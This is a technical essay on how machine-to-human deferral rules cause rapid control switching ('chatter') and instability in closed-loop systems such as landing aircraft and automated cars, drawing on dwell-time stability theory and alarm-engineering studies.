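# Handover Chatter and Hysteresis When a Machine Defers Control to a Human

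## Deferral when control decisions repeat many times a second

Deferral is a machine's decision to let a human act in its place. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied it for tasks that arrive one at a time, such as reading chest X-rays, where a program either names the disease or passes the image to a radiologist. Engineers have also applied the idea to robots, cars and aircraft. In these systems, a controller trained on data scores how reliable its next action is and lets a human take control when the score falls too low.

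A deferral rule that is sound for X-rays can cause problems in a cockpit, even if the code is identical. A cockpit controller applies the rule again at every step, perhaps ten times a second, and nothing in the rule keeps each decision consistent with the last. Control can then pass back and forth between the human and the machine faster than either can use it, which engineers call chatter.

### One case at a time

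Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier gives an answer for each case x, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the human expert answers. Whoever answers incurs the loss for a wrong answer, and asking the human can carry an extra cost. Write M(x) for the machine's expected loss on the case, H(x) for the human's, and c(x) for the cost of asking. The best policy is then to defer whenever

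M(x) > H(x) + c(x).

Suppose the classifier has an 80% chance of being right about an image and the human has a 95% chance, and count each error as a loss of 1. The machine's expected loss is 0.20 and the human's is 0.05. If asking the human adds a loss of 0.10, the machine should defer, because the total of 0.15 is less than 0.20. If asking adds 0.20, the machine should keep the case, because the total would be 0.25. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) still uses this rule, treating a query as worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the loss added by asking.

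A fixed confidence threshold is the special case in which the human's error rate e and the penalty c for deferring are the same for every decision. If the machine is right with probability s, its expected loss is 1 − s, and the expected loss from deferring is e + c. The machine should therefore defer when s < 1 − e − c. If the human errs 5% of the time and the penalty is 0.15, the threshold is 0.80.

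How much a team gains this way depends on how the classifier is trained. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs that crowdworkers had labelled, and simulated an average human by sampling from those labels. This simulated human alone was right 95.22% of the time, and the team was right 96.29% of the time. The classifier handled about 52% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. A rival method trained the classifier separately, then compared its confidence with an estimate of the human's. The team using that method scored 95.09%, no better than the human alone.

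All of this assumes that the cases are independent, which is almost trivially true in image labelling. Passing image 41 to the human does not change image 42. The total loss is therefore a sum of separate terms, and getting each term right minimises the sum. Alternating between machine and human on every image would add nothing to the loss beyond the fees for consulting the human. The human can weaken this independence a little. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts of limited capacity, where the amount one more referral adds to the loss depends on the current state of the system, but even there a referral does not change what the next case contains.

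Roboticists have adopted the threshold with little change. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied a classifier that recognises human activities and acts only when its uncertainty is low enough. On one video dataset, acting on only the most confident tenth of its predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Swapping one standard uncertainty measure for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the choice of threshold mattered far more than the measure used.

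Gaus and colleagues then ran a simple simulation in which a robot picks left, straight or right to get through a passage, or defers to a cautious fallback policy. As the robot acted alone more often, its collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352. However, the robot makes only one choice per run, and deferring has a fixed cost. They acknowledge that their cost formula is not a full control-theoretic one. When they changed the fallback from waiting safely to driving straight on, collisions rose substantially. What happens after the machine defers therefore matters, and a fixed cost does not account for it.

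### Forecasts and sentences

In time-series forecasting, a system can decide repeatedly whether to defer, though it does not yet control anything. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, in each round, either issues its own forecast or consults an expert for a fee. It consults when the expert's expected squared error plus the fee is smaller than its own expected squared error, which is the X-ray rule with a different loss. The experts in the paper's tests are statistical models. How often the system consults depends on the fee. On one dataset, with a fee of 0.22, it consulted in 8 of 472 rounds. On another, it consulted in every round when advice was free and in none at the highest fee.

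These choices do not affect the series. Montreuil and colleagues say that consulting changes which forecasts the system sees "but not the target", and they contrast this with deferral as control. Each interval also ends before the next decision begins. A choice does affect what the system knows, because one expert's forecast carries information about the other experts and about later values of the target. But tomorrow's temperature is the same whoever predicted it. Alternating between the system's own forecast and an expert's in every round would therefore do no harm beyond the fees.

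Text generation is a step closer to control. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) let a model write a sequence token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and defer individual tokens to an expert. The model predicts each new token from the sequence so far, including the expert's tokens, so a good early token can prevent later mistakes. Rayan and Tewari also describe a one-time version, in which the expert takes over at a chosen point and finishes the sequence. Their setting does not account for time passing while the expert thinks, which matters in control because an aircraft keeps moving during that delay.

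### What changes in a closed loop

In closed-loop control, each action changes the situation from which the next action starts. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, write this in the usual form:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Here x(t) is the state at step t, for instance an aircraft's position, speed and attitude, u(t) is the command at that step, and f stands for the physics. When a human and a machine share the task, u(t) comes from whichever of them has control. The controller computes its confidence from what it observes of the state, so the choice of who acts now affects the next confidence score, which doesn't happen in image classification.

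Suppose a controller has learned from recordings of pilots who kept close to the runway centreline. A slightly wrong correction moves the aircraft a metre to one side. The view from there is slightly less like the recordings, so the next correction is likely to be a little worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this drift covariate shift, in which a policy's own actions take it into unfamiliar states, where its accuracy falls further.

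Simchowitz and colleagues constructed control tasks in which an imitator trained only on an expert's demonstrations can make errors in operation that grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the expert's own data. They proved that this can happen even when the physics is stable, so that disturbances die away by themselves, and both the expert and the imitator behave smoothly and predictably. This is a worst-case result about tasks built to be hard, and it does not imply that a typical landing system drifts exponentially. In their simulations, more complex types of policy did better, and so did policies that executed four or eight actions in a row before taking a new observation. The result matters for deferral because the X-ray rule would use the error rate on recorded data for M(x), and a low rate can badly understate the loss from leaving the machine in control.

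In a closed loop, the comparison between the machine's loss and the human's also has to include whatever follows from the state each leaves behind. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) call rules based only on the immediate outcome "myopic".

Repeated decisions create a further problem that doesn't arise with a set of X-rays, where each borderline case is decided once. An aircraft's state hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so a borderline situation stays borderline over successive steps. If the confidence score contains any noise, the machine may defer at one step and not at the next. Each decision could be defensible on its own, but the sequence could still be useless to a pilot.

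A human also needs time to take over, whereas the X-ray rule treats asking as instantaneous, or at least lets the case wait. *When Context Dominates* (2026), on drivers who take over from automated cars, describes a takeover as a cognitive and physical process that takes time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a handover to a human needs a defined transition and a bounded delay, and that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay is longer than the remaining safety margin. Stopping is not always safe, since a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. An aeroplane on its landing approach cannot stop at all. It can abandon the approach and climb away, but someone has to fly that manoeuvre too.

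The human's expected loss, H(x), depends on what the pilot has just been doing as well as on the state of the aircraft. A pilot who has been flying for the past twenty seconds and one who looked up half a second ago may see the same view through the windscreen but have quite different chances of handling the situation well. A rule that scores each step separately assigns both pilots the same expected loss.

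### Authority, handover and return

*Authority* is the power to determine the command that reaches the vehicle or robot at a given moment. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) treats it as a variable with two values, human or autonomous, and that simplification is adequate until we discuss blended control. A *handover* is a change of authority from machine to human, and a *return* is the reverse. The *operator* is the human who can take control.

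The *switching rule* is the logic that determines who has authority. Robotics papers often call the operator the "supervisor", but some control papers use that word for the switching rule. A simple switching rule compares a threshold with a *confidence score*, a number that estimates how reliable the machine's next action is. Other signals can also trigger a handover. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) mentions the precision a task demands, as when a robot has to fit an object into a tight space.

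Deferral is the machine's decision to give a human control, while a handover is a change in who commands the vehicle. A pilot who seizes the controls unprompted causes a handover without deferral, and a controller can defer without the pilot noticing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers record who controlled the machine, when authority changed, and whether the recipient assumed control. If this is unclear, each party may expect the other to act.

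### An approach with ten decisions a second

This section uses an invented example. A learned controller guides an aircraft through the last minute of its approach to a runway, with a pilot on board as the operator. The controller makes 10 decisions a second, or 600 in all. At each step it computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.80, the pilot has authority for that step; otherwise the controller does. The controller keeps computing the score while the pilot is flying, so the same threshold applies to both handover and return. Over the approach, the score averages 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

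The numbers are made up, but the kind of system is realistic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing guidance system among the worked cases in the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, and lists managing "shared operational authority" among the challenges. In 2026 EASA put a proposed third issue out for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where the human is remote or absent.

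The threshold of 0.80 is reasonable for a single decision. It is the value worked out above for a human who errs 5% of the time and a penalty of 0.15 for asking, and the controller's average score is above it. But the threshold is only one standard deviation below that average, so ordinary fluctuations will reach it during a flight. An airliner at a typical approach speed of 70 metres a second covers 7 metres between one decision and the next. If the pilot needed two seconds to take over (an illustrative figure), the aircraft would fly 140 metres and the switching rule would run 20 more times. Any of those 20 decisions could return authority to the controller before the pilot had made a correction.

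## How a single confidence threshold causes rapid switching

Chatter is switching authority so rapidly that neither party can use its turn in control. Whether switching counts as chatter depends on how long a useful turn takes as well as how often authority changes. Two computers might work well with turns lasting a tenth of a second, but the pilot in the landing example needs two seconds just to take over.

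Process engineers see the same problem in alarms that compare a temperature or a water level with a fixed limit. They call an alarm "chattering" when it switches repeatedly between the alarm and normal states within a short time. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which chattering accounted for over 70% of alarms on average. These alarms inform the operator without changing who is in control, but the measurements cross their limits in the same way a confidence score crosses its threshold, and plants have recorded millions of these crossings.

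With a single threshold, chatter can come from noise in the confidence score, from two controllers that steer towards different goals, or from a controller that keeps undoing the human's corrections. These causes can occur together, but a fix for one may not help with another.

### Noise in the score

Suppose that nothing about the aircraft's situation changes during the minute, and that each score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with the same average (0.85) and standard deviation (0.05) as before. The score then falls below the threshold of 0.80 with probability p = 0.159. Authority changes whenever one score is below the threshold and the next is above it, or the reverse. Each order has probability p(1 − p), and N steps contain N − 1 neighbouring pairs, so the expected number of switches is

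2p(1 − p)(N − 1).

Control switches about 160 times over the 600 steps in the minute. The pilot has authority for about 95 steps, or 9.5 seconds in total, split into about 80 turns. A turn continues only if the next score is also low (probability 0.159), so 84% of the pilot's turns last a single step. An unbroken run of 20 low scores, long enough for the pilot to take over, practically never happens.

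Real alarms can behave much like this. At a Chinese power station that Wang and colleagues studied, an alarm sounded when the hottest and coolest of 54 temperature sensors differed by more than 8 degrees. Noise from all 54 sensors affected that difference. In one hour of one-second readings, the alarm sounded 105 times and never lasted longer than two readings.

Independent scores are a harsh assumption for an aircraft, whose state changes so little between steps that neighbouring scores will usually be correlated. Write ρ for that correlation, and take the case in which the average score sits exactly on the threshold. For normally distributed scores, the probability that two neighbours are both above the threshold is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, as Finch (2019), in *Number of Sign Changes*, sets out. The probability that both are below it is the same. What remains is the probability of a switch,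 which simplifies to

arccos(ρ)/π.

Finch traces this result to work by Stephen Rice in 1945. With ρ = 0, the probability is one half. With ρ = 0.95, it is 0.101, which still gives about 60 switches a minute. The table below also applies the model to the landing example, where the average score is one standard deviation above the threshold. The table's second column assumes that a fluctuation shrinks by the factor ρ at every step.

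| Correlation between neighbouring scores | Time for a fluctuation to fade to about a third | Switches a minute, average score on the threshold | Switches a minute, average score one standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 160 |
| 0.90 | 1 second | 86 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 2 seconds | 61 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 27 | 16 |

Correlation therefore reduces the switching a good deal but does not solve the problem. Even when fluctuations take ten seconds to fade, control in the landing example still switches between the pilot and the machine about every four seconds.

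The switches also come in bursts. Nyberg, Lizana and Ambjörnsson, in *Zero-Crossing Statistics for Non-Markovian Time Series* (2017), point out that crossings are generally not independent, because the chance of a crossing depends on the path that led up to it. A score that has just crossed the threshold is usually still close to it. Finch's formulas for three successive observations imply that, with ρ = 0.95 and the average on the threshold, about 30% of switches are followed by another at the next step, compared with an overall rate of 10% per step. The average turn lasts about a second, but nearly a third of turns last a tenth of a second.

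In this model, a faster computer that checks the score more often causes more switching. If the switching rule ran 100 times a second and the score's fluctuations still took two seconds to fade, the expected number of switches would rise from about 60 a minute to about 190. The rule would detect more of the score's small movements across the threshold, even though the score would spend no more time near it.

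An obvious response is to smooth the score, for example by having the rule use the average of the last ten scores. If the noise is again independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.016, so the threshold is now more than three standard deviations away. The expected number of switches drops from 160 a minute to about one every two minutes, but the rule reacts roughly half a second late.

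Smoothing works there because the average score was some way above the threshold. If the aircraft enters a patch of haze where the average score is exactly at the threshold of 0.80, control still switches about 86 times a minute. Smoothing makes the fluctuations smaller, but when the average is at the threshold, even tiny fluctuations cross it.

### Controllers with different goals

So far, the switching has not affected the score. In a closed loop it can, and this may hold the system where the choice is most sensitive to noise. De Priester and Sanfelice (2025) demonstrate this in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* with an object that moves along a line and must settle at either −1 or 1.

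One policy heads for −1 and the other for 1. Each sets its speed equal to the remaining distance to its target, up to one unit a second. Every 0.05 seconds, the switching rule compares learned estimates of how well each policy would do from the measured position and picks the better one. Between the two targets, it picks the policy whose target is nearer, and at exactly zero it picks the one heading for −1. With perfect measurements, the object reached a target from every starting point the researchers plotted.

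They then added an error of 0.3 to the measured position and reversed its sign at every step. Suppose the object starts at 0.02, just to the right of the middle, and the first error is −0.3. The object appears to be at −0.28, so the rule picks the left-hand policy, which moves it 0.05 to the left, to −0.03. The next error is +0.3, so the object appears to be at 0.27, and the right-hand policy moves it back to 0.02. This repeats indefinitely and the object never reaches either target, although either policy alone would have reached its own within a few seconds.

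Starting a little further from the middle does not necessarily help, because at 0.2 an error of 0.3 can still put the measured position on the wrong side of zero. This example assumes that each policy sets its speed from the true position. The object is only 0.8 from the right-hand policy's target, so that policy moves it 0.04 in one step, while the left-hand policy runs at the speed limit and moves it 0.05. After one step of each, the object is closer to the middle, where wrong choices are most likely.

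De Priester and Sanfelice give general conditions for this kind of trap. Two policies must look equally good at the boundary, and following either one must improve its own estimated prospects and worsen the other's. In their example, the preferred policy also changes near −1.6 and 1.6, outside the targets, but both policies push the object in the same direction there, so it passes straight through however often the rule switches.

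The alternating error is a worst case, and the paper likens it to an adversary trying to cause chatter. Random error of a similar size would be less effective. If the object is at 0.1 and the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured position is on the correct side about 63% of the time. The object then drifts outwards on average and eventually gets away, after some wasted switching. On the other hand, noise is not always necessary. In a second simulation, with four targets on a plane, chatter arose from at least one starting point with no measurement error at all. (The remedy de Priester and Sanfelice propose is a timer that predicts how long to keep each choice.)

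The same switching can cause a collision. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle to drive around an obstacle, and the trained policy steered left from one side of the centre line and right from the other. With measurement noise of 0.1, the vehicle got past the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side. When it started in the middle, it alternated between left and right and drove into the obstacle, although either route was safe on its own.

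Neither study involved human participants, so they show what is mathematically possible, not how often it would happen to a pilot. The nearest equivalent on a landing approach would be an airport with two parallel runways, where the pilot is lining up with the left one and the controller with the right one. If authority switched every few steps, the aircraft could keep heading for the grass between the runways. This problem does not arise when both steer for the same centreline, though authority can still chatter for other reasons.

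### A controller that undoes each correction

Now take away the noise altogether, and let both parties aim for the same runway. Suppose the score falls steadily with distance from the centreline and reaches 0.80 at 5 metres. The controller has a small fault that makes the aircraft drift outwards at half a metre a second. The pilot needs two seconds to take over, during which the drift continues, and then steers back at one metre a second. (These figures are invented too.)

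The rule hands authority to the pilot at 5 metres, and the pilot starts correcting at 6. One second later the aircraft is back at 5 metres with a score of 0.80, and the rule returns authority to the controller. The drift resumes, and within a step or two the score is too low again. Each cycle takes a little over three seconds, so authority changes nearly 40 times a minute. The score is accurate throughout and the rule applies it correctly, but the rule returns authority at the edge of the region where the controller can handle the aircraft, while the fault is still present.

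Smoothing the score slows the switching but doesn't remove its cause. If the rule uses the average score over the last four seconds, it lags by about two seconds when the score changes steadily. The handover then comes at 6 metres, and the pilot's correction starts at 7. Control returns to the controller at 3 metres, and the aircraft takes six seconds to drift back out to 6. The full cycle now takes 12 seconds, so authority changes ten times a minute. A longer average would lengthen the cycle further but wouldn't end it, because averaging changes only the score, and the switching comes from how the controller flies. The delay also lets the aircraft stray to 7 metres instead of 6.

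*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence of this pattern. It tested an earlier method called SafeDAgger with a human operator and a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. SafeDAgger uses a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the human's. It hands control to the human if so and returns it to the robot if not, so one threshold serves both directions.

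Over ten trials, control switched 53 times and the human supplied 34 actions, little more than one per turn. Only two trials succeeded. Five reached the limit of 15 actions, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to human turns that ended before the robot had finished the difficult part of the task. Their own method, which kept the human in control for longer, switched control 21 times and succeeded in eight of ten trials. Ten trials per method is a small sample. Their method also returned control based on the human's actual actions instead of the classifier's prediction, so fewer switches may not fully explain its higher success rate.

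Filters set for noise can also fail to stop chatter caused by slow cycles. *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation* (Wang and Chen, 2014) describes a water-level alarm that sounded 244 times in a day as the level rose and fell around the alarm limit. Only 101 of the gaps between alarms were shorter than 20 seconds, so a filter that bridges gaps of up to 20 seconds would leave more than half of the alarms in place. The alarm had been chattering since the plant opened over six months earlier, and Wang and Chen had to match the filter to the length of the cycle. Wang and colleagues mention another alarm that followed an on–off control loop with a period of 43 minutes.

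### Fast switching without chatter

Frequent changes of control can be appropriate. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways, a quick handover to the pilot and a quick return may be right, provided the pilot has time to make the correction. When changing control takes almost no time, many short turns can even be better than fewer long ones. Hoque and colleagues found this in two of their three simulated locomotion tasks, where an algorithm stood in for the human. SafeDAgger's frequent switching took less of the supervisor's time as long as each change of control lasted less than about 4.3 actions in one task and about 7.6 in the other.

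A struggle for control between the pilot and the controller can look like chatter in a simple log. Suppose the pilot sees a truck on the runway that the controller has not detected, and pulls the nose up. The controller's confidence score is still 0.90, so a rule based only on the score returns authority to the controller at the next step, and the pilot pulls up again. Authority changes many times in a few seconds, although the score never came near the threshold. Smoothing the score or moving the threshold slightly would not prevent this, because the pilot needs a rule that keeps the pilot in control after an override.

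*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* models agreed handovers and overrides separately. While the machine has control, a handover that both parties request always takes effect. If only the human acts, control changes with a probability that represents how likely the human is to exercise the override. Once the human has control, the machine can regain it only if both agree, so it can't immediately take control back, and the pilot would have to override it only once.

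Investigators need a log of both the score and the operator's inputs to tell the two situations apart. If the score crossed the threshold just before each handover, the rule is chattering. If the score stayed high and the operator moved the controls before each handover, the operator is taking control while the rule still assigns it to the machine.

### Measuring chatter

The simplest measure is the number of switches per episode, counted in both directions. Hoque and colleagues define its expected value as the sum, over all steps, of the probability that control changes at that step. The formula for independent noise is the special case in which this probability is the same at every step. Because episodes differ in length, comparing systems also requires the rate per minute.

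The number of switches doesn't show how they are spaced. Ten switches spread evenly over a minute leave turns of more than five seconds, but if all ten happen within one second, neither party gets a usable turn until the burst is over. It therefore helps to record the length of every turn and examine the distribution separately for each party. In the landing example with independent noise, the controller's turns last 6.3 steps on average and the pilot's only 1.2, a difference that a single average over both would hide.

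Averaging can also hide chatter in alarm systems. One index averages the reciprocals of the times between successive alarms and defines chatter as a result of 0.05 per second or more, which corresponds to three alarms a minute. Wang and Chen found that this index misses chatter when a few long gaps outweigh the short ones. It also misses an alarm that comes on for a moment and returns much later. They instead flag each alarm that lasts less than 20 seconds or returns within 20 seconds of clearing. The 20-second limit comes from the same rule of thumb of three alarms a minute, and Wang and Chen add that 20 seconds is usually too short for an operator to act.

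Mobile-phone engineers have a similar measure for phones that jump back and forth between two radio cells. *Mobility enhancements in heterogeneous networks* (2012), a report from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, sets a minimum time for a phone to stay with a cell, long enough to establish a reliable connection and send data efficiently. The report recommends one second for simulations, and divides the number of shorter stays by the number of successful changes of cell. It separately counts "ping-pongs", in which the phone returns to the cell it has just left. TU Berlin's online textbook *Handover and Mobility* puts the usual window for a ping-pong at one to five seconds. When there are only two parties, every short turn between two switches is a ping-pong, because control can only return to the party that just gave it up.

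The same reasoning gives a minimum useful length for the pilot's turns. If the pilot needs two seconds to take over and three more to make a worthwhile correction, any turn under five seconds is too short. Almost all of the pilot's turns are too short when the scores are independent, and so are the three-second turns when the pilot corrects the drifting controller without smoothing.

With the four-second average, however, that pilot's turns last six seconds, so none counts as too short, even though the aircraft still strays 7 metres from the centreline every 12 seconds. The regularity of the turns is a better clue here, because a repeating fault tends to produce turns of nearly equal length, whereas noise produces turns of widely varying length. Wang and Chen therefore use a second check, which flags an alarm whose durations or gaps stay constant, however long they are.

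## When switching itself destabilises the controlled system

A controller is stable if it brings the vehicle back to its target after a disturbance. A pilot and a learned controller can each be stable alone, yet alternating between them can make the aircraft swing further from the centreline each time. This can happen without noise, a fault in either party or disagreement about the runway. It can also happen without rapid switching, since holding control for one to five seconds at a time can be enough.

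### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, adapt a textbook example with two variables, x₁ and x₂. To give it a physical meaning, let x₁ be the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and x₂ roughly its sideways speed, with time in seconds. One controller produces the motion

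dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 0.1x₂,

and the other produces

dx₁/dt = −0.03x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.03x₂.

The four coefficients in each line form one of the example's two matrices. Both controllers act like a spring with a little friction, but the first (the stiff controller) pulls back twice as hard at a given distance as the second (the soft controller). The swings shrink by about 10% a second under the stiff controller alone and by about 3% a second under the soft one alone.

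Suppose the aircraft starts 1 metre to the right of the centreline with x₂ = 0, and the stiff controller steers for 1.11 seconds. The aircraft reaches the centreline moving left at 1.27 metres a second, and the soft controller then takes over. It pulls less strongly, so the aircraft travels 1.21 metres to the left before swinging back across the centreline. After 4.71 seconds under the soft controller, the aircraft reaches its furthest point on the right, now 1.10 metres out, and the stiff controller takes over again.

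Each cycle lasts 5.8 seconds and widens the swing by about 10%, so the swing reaches about 2.6 metres after a minute. On a graph of speed against distance, the path would spiral inwards under either controller alone, but it spirals outwards when control alternates between them.

The growth comes from the energy stored in the springs. In suitable units, the energy is 2x₁² + x₂² under the stiff controller and x₁² + x₂² under the soft one. These are equal at the centreline, so switching there adds no energy. At the widest point, where x₂ = 0, switching from soft to stiff doubles the energy, as swapping in a stiffer spring at the same stretch would. Friction removes only about 40% of the energy over a cycle, so the total rises by a factor of 1.21, or 1.10 squared.

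The outcome therefore depends on when the switches happen as well as how often. The table follows from the same equations.

| Who steers | Length of turns | Effect on the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff from the widest point to the centreline, then soft for three-quarters of a swing | 1.1 and 4.7 seconds | Grows 10% every 5.8 seconds |
| Stiff towards the centreline, soft away from it | 1.1 and 1.6 seconds | Grows 21% every 2.7 seconds |
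| Soft towards the centreline, stiff away from it | 1.6 and 1.1 seconds | Shrinks 40% every 2.7 seconds |
| Alternating at every step | 0.1 seconds each | Shrinks 6% a second |

With the same turn lengths, one order makes the swing grow and the other damps it faster than either controller could alone. Alternating between the controllers ten times a second is also stable, because the aircraft then responds as if to a single spring of medium stiffness. A pilot could do nothing useful in such short turns, but this aircraft would stay on course.

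### How slow is slow enough

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved in 1999 that switching between stable linear systems preserves stability if it is slow enough on average. Write N(s, t) for the number of switches between times s and t. The switching has an *average dwell time* of τ if, for every choice of s and t,

N(s, t) ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ.

The constant N₀, which Hespanha and Morse call the chatter bound, allows for bursts of switches. With τ = 3 seconds and N₀ = 5, a minute can contain at most 25 switches, and about five of them can come almost at once. A rule that makes every turn last at least τ satisfies the condition with N₀ = 1.

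The theorem also needs an energy function Vᵢ(x) for each mode i, where a mode means that a particular party has authority. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. It need not be physical energy, but it must meet two conditions. While mode i is active, its energy must decay at a rate of at least λ:

dVᵢ/dt ≤ −λVᵢ.

For every state x and every pair of modes i and j, the energies must also satisfy

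Vᵢ(x) ≤ μVⱼ(x),

so that a switch can raise the energy by a factor of μ at most. The system is then stable if, in the form given in lecture slides by Mitra,

τ > ln(μ)/λ.

To see why, suppose N switches have happened after t seconds. The energy is then at most μᴺe^(−λt) times its starting value. Since N is at most N₀ + t/τ, the energy is also at most

μ^(N₀) · e^(−(λ − ln(μ)/τ)t)

times its starting value. This shrinks towards zero whenever τ exceeds ln(μ)/λ, because friction then removes more energy between switches than the switches add.

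If μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the bound is 1.39/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds, which allows roughly 22 switches a minute. The landing example with independent scores had 160. With a correlation of 0.99 it had 16, which is below the limit but is an average over many approaches. The theorem requires a limit that holds in every interval, and when the score is noisy, this is guaranteed only if the switching rule enforces it.

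N₀ does not appear in the bound on τ, but it affects how far the aircraft can stray before it settles, through the factor μ^(N₀). With μ = 4 and N₀ = 5, the theorem allows the energy to rise by a factor of 1,024 before it decays. If energy grows with the square of distance, that is a 32-fold increase in distance from the centreline. This is a worst case, but a guarantee that the aircraft will eventually settle is of little use with a minute left before touchdown.

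For the two springs, the energy doubles at every other switch. Dividing the stiff controller's energy by √2 spreads this growth evenly across the switches, which gives μ = 1.41. The slower of the two decay rates is λ = 0.06, so the bound is 5.8 seconds. Della Rossa and Tanwani lowered it to 5.47 seconds by using a computer to search a wider class of energy functions. They also proved that the pair is stable if every turn lasts at least 2.1 seconds. The pattern that made the swing grow had an average turn of 2.9 seconds, so a minimum that is safe for each turn can be unsafe as an average.

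The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the stable tenth-of-a-second switching shows. No limit is needed if a single energy function decays under both controllers, because then μ = 1 and the bound is zero. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reports that, for linear systems, such a function exists exactly when the system is stable under every possible switching pattern. Two springs of equal stiffness share such a function, even if their friction differs. Making the machine respond about as strongly as the human does could therefore help as much as slowing the switches. Shorten and colleagues add that well-timed switching can sometimes stabilise a system whose modes are all unstable.

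### Simulated transfers between a driver and an automated car

To apply the theorem to a human, engineers need equations for how the human steers. *The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver* (Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo, 2016) gives such equations for a car. Steering passed between a driver and an automatic lane-keeping controller, while cruise control held the speed.

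The stability calculation used a model car that could move sideways and rotate, with tyres that produced a sideways force proportional to their slip angle. The automatic controller turned the steering wheel according to the expected error 50 metres ahead and its rate of change. The simulated driver looked 15 metres ahead, with delays to represent reaction and muscle movement. The driver's gain, which sets how strongly the driver corrects an error, was 1.

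A numerical search then gave a sufficient average dwell time of 5.13 seconds, or just under 12 switches a minute. Every switching rate calculated for the landing example is higher than that, although an aircraft would have its own bound. Because the limit applies to the average, a long turn can make up for a short one. The thesis behind the study, *The design and analysis of steering interactions between automated vehicle and human* (Kaustubh, 2014), limits the automated turns to 1.5 seconds, so the driver's turns must last at least 8.76 seconds.

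Kaustubh and colleagues compared two simulated 30-second runs, each with a 3-metre lane change. In one run, control switched between the driver and the automation every second, and the steering torque and sideways acceleration kept oscillating. In the other, the automation steered for the first 5 seconds, the driver for the next 15 and the automation for the last 10, and the oscillations died away.

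This result agrees with the theorem but tests it only weakly. The average turns were 1 and 10 seconds, so neither run shows what happens near 5.13 seconds. The driver steered through the whole lane change only in the slower run, which may explain part of the difference. The oscillations persisted in the faster run, but Kaustubh and colleagues do not report that they grew, as they would in an unstable system. No human took part in either run.

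In another simulation, a human steered with a joystick while a lane-keeping system added its own steering command. The system switched between levels of cooperation, and the researchers varied the minimum time between lane changes. When that time was shorter, the human and the system conflicted more often, and both made larger control efforts. This is only indirect evidence about dwell times, because the limit applied to lane changes rather than changes of authority, and the human's and system's commands were combined throughout.

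### What the theorem requires of a human

The bound of 5.13 seconds applies to one simulated driver. When Kaustubh and colleagues raised the gain from 1 to 3, to represent a stressed driver, the steering torque oscillated more. With a gain of 2, switching ten seconds or more into the run caused severe oscillations. The gain that kept the car within 0.3 metres of its path also depended on speed, falling from 2 at 90 km/h to 1.2 at 120 km/h. Each combination of driver and speed has its own λ and μ, so a designer would have to calculate the bound for the worst plausible driver.

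The theorem also assumes that each party is stable when left in control. The drifting controller in the previous section is not, and giving it longer turns would make the problem worse. A machine that defers when its confidence is low is most likely to hand over when its own stability is doubtful. Extensions of the theorem allow unstable modes, provided the system spends enough time in stable ones.

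A further assumption is that each party follows the same control law throughout its turn. A pilot's behaviour is still changing while they take over, and if turns are very short, the pilot never reaches the steady behaviour the equations describe.

Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, analyse systems in which a controller receives both the state and the switching signal late. Their stability guarantee requires upper limits on those delays as well as a minimum average dwell time. A pilot can have both kinds of delay, reacting late to the aircraft's movement and noticing late that authority has changed.

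Finally, both parties must have the same target, so the theorem does not cover a pilot and a controller lining up with different runways. For a human operator, ln(μ)/λ is therefore a useful first estimate of how long turns should be, but it does not guarantee stability.

### The jump in command at a handover

Even a single switch can disturb the aircraft. Suppose the controller is holding 3 degrees of rudder against a crosswind while the pilot's pedals are centred. At the handover, the command drops from 3 degrees to zero in one step, and the aircraft starts to turn before the pilot has done anything. If authority returns to the controller a tenth of a second later, the command jumps back to 3 degrees.

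*Switching from autopilot to the driver* (2020) estimates the brief disturbance that follows a takeover in a car and derives from it an indicator of how safe the takeover will be. In a comparison with simulations, the indicator captured the effects of different system parameters, though it was slightly conservative.

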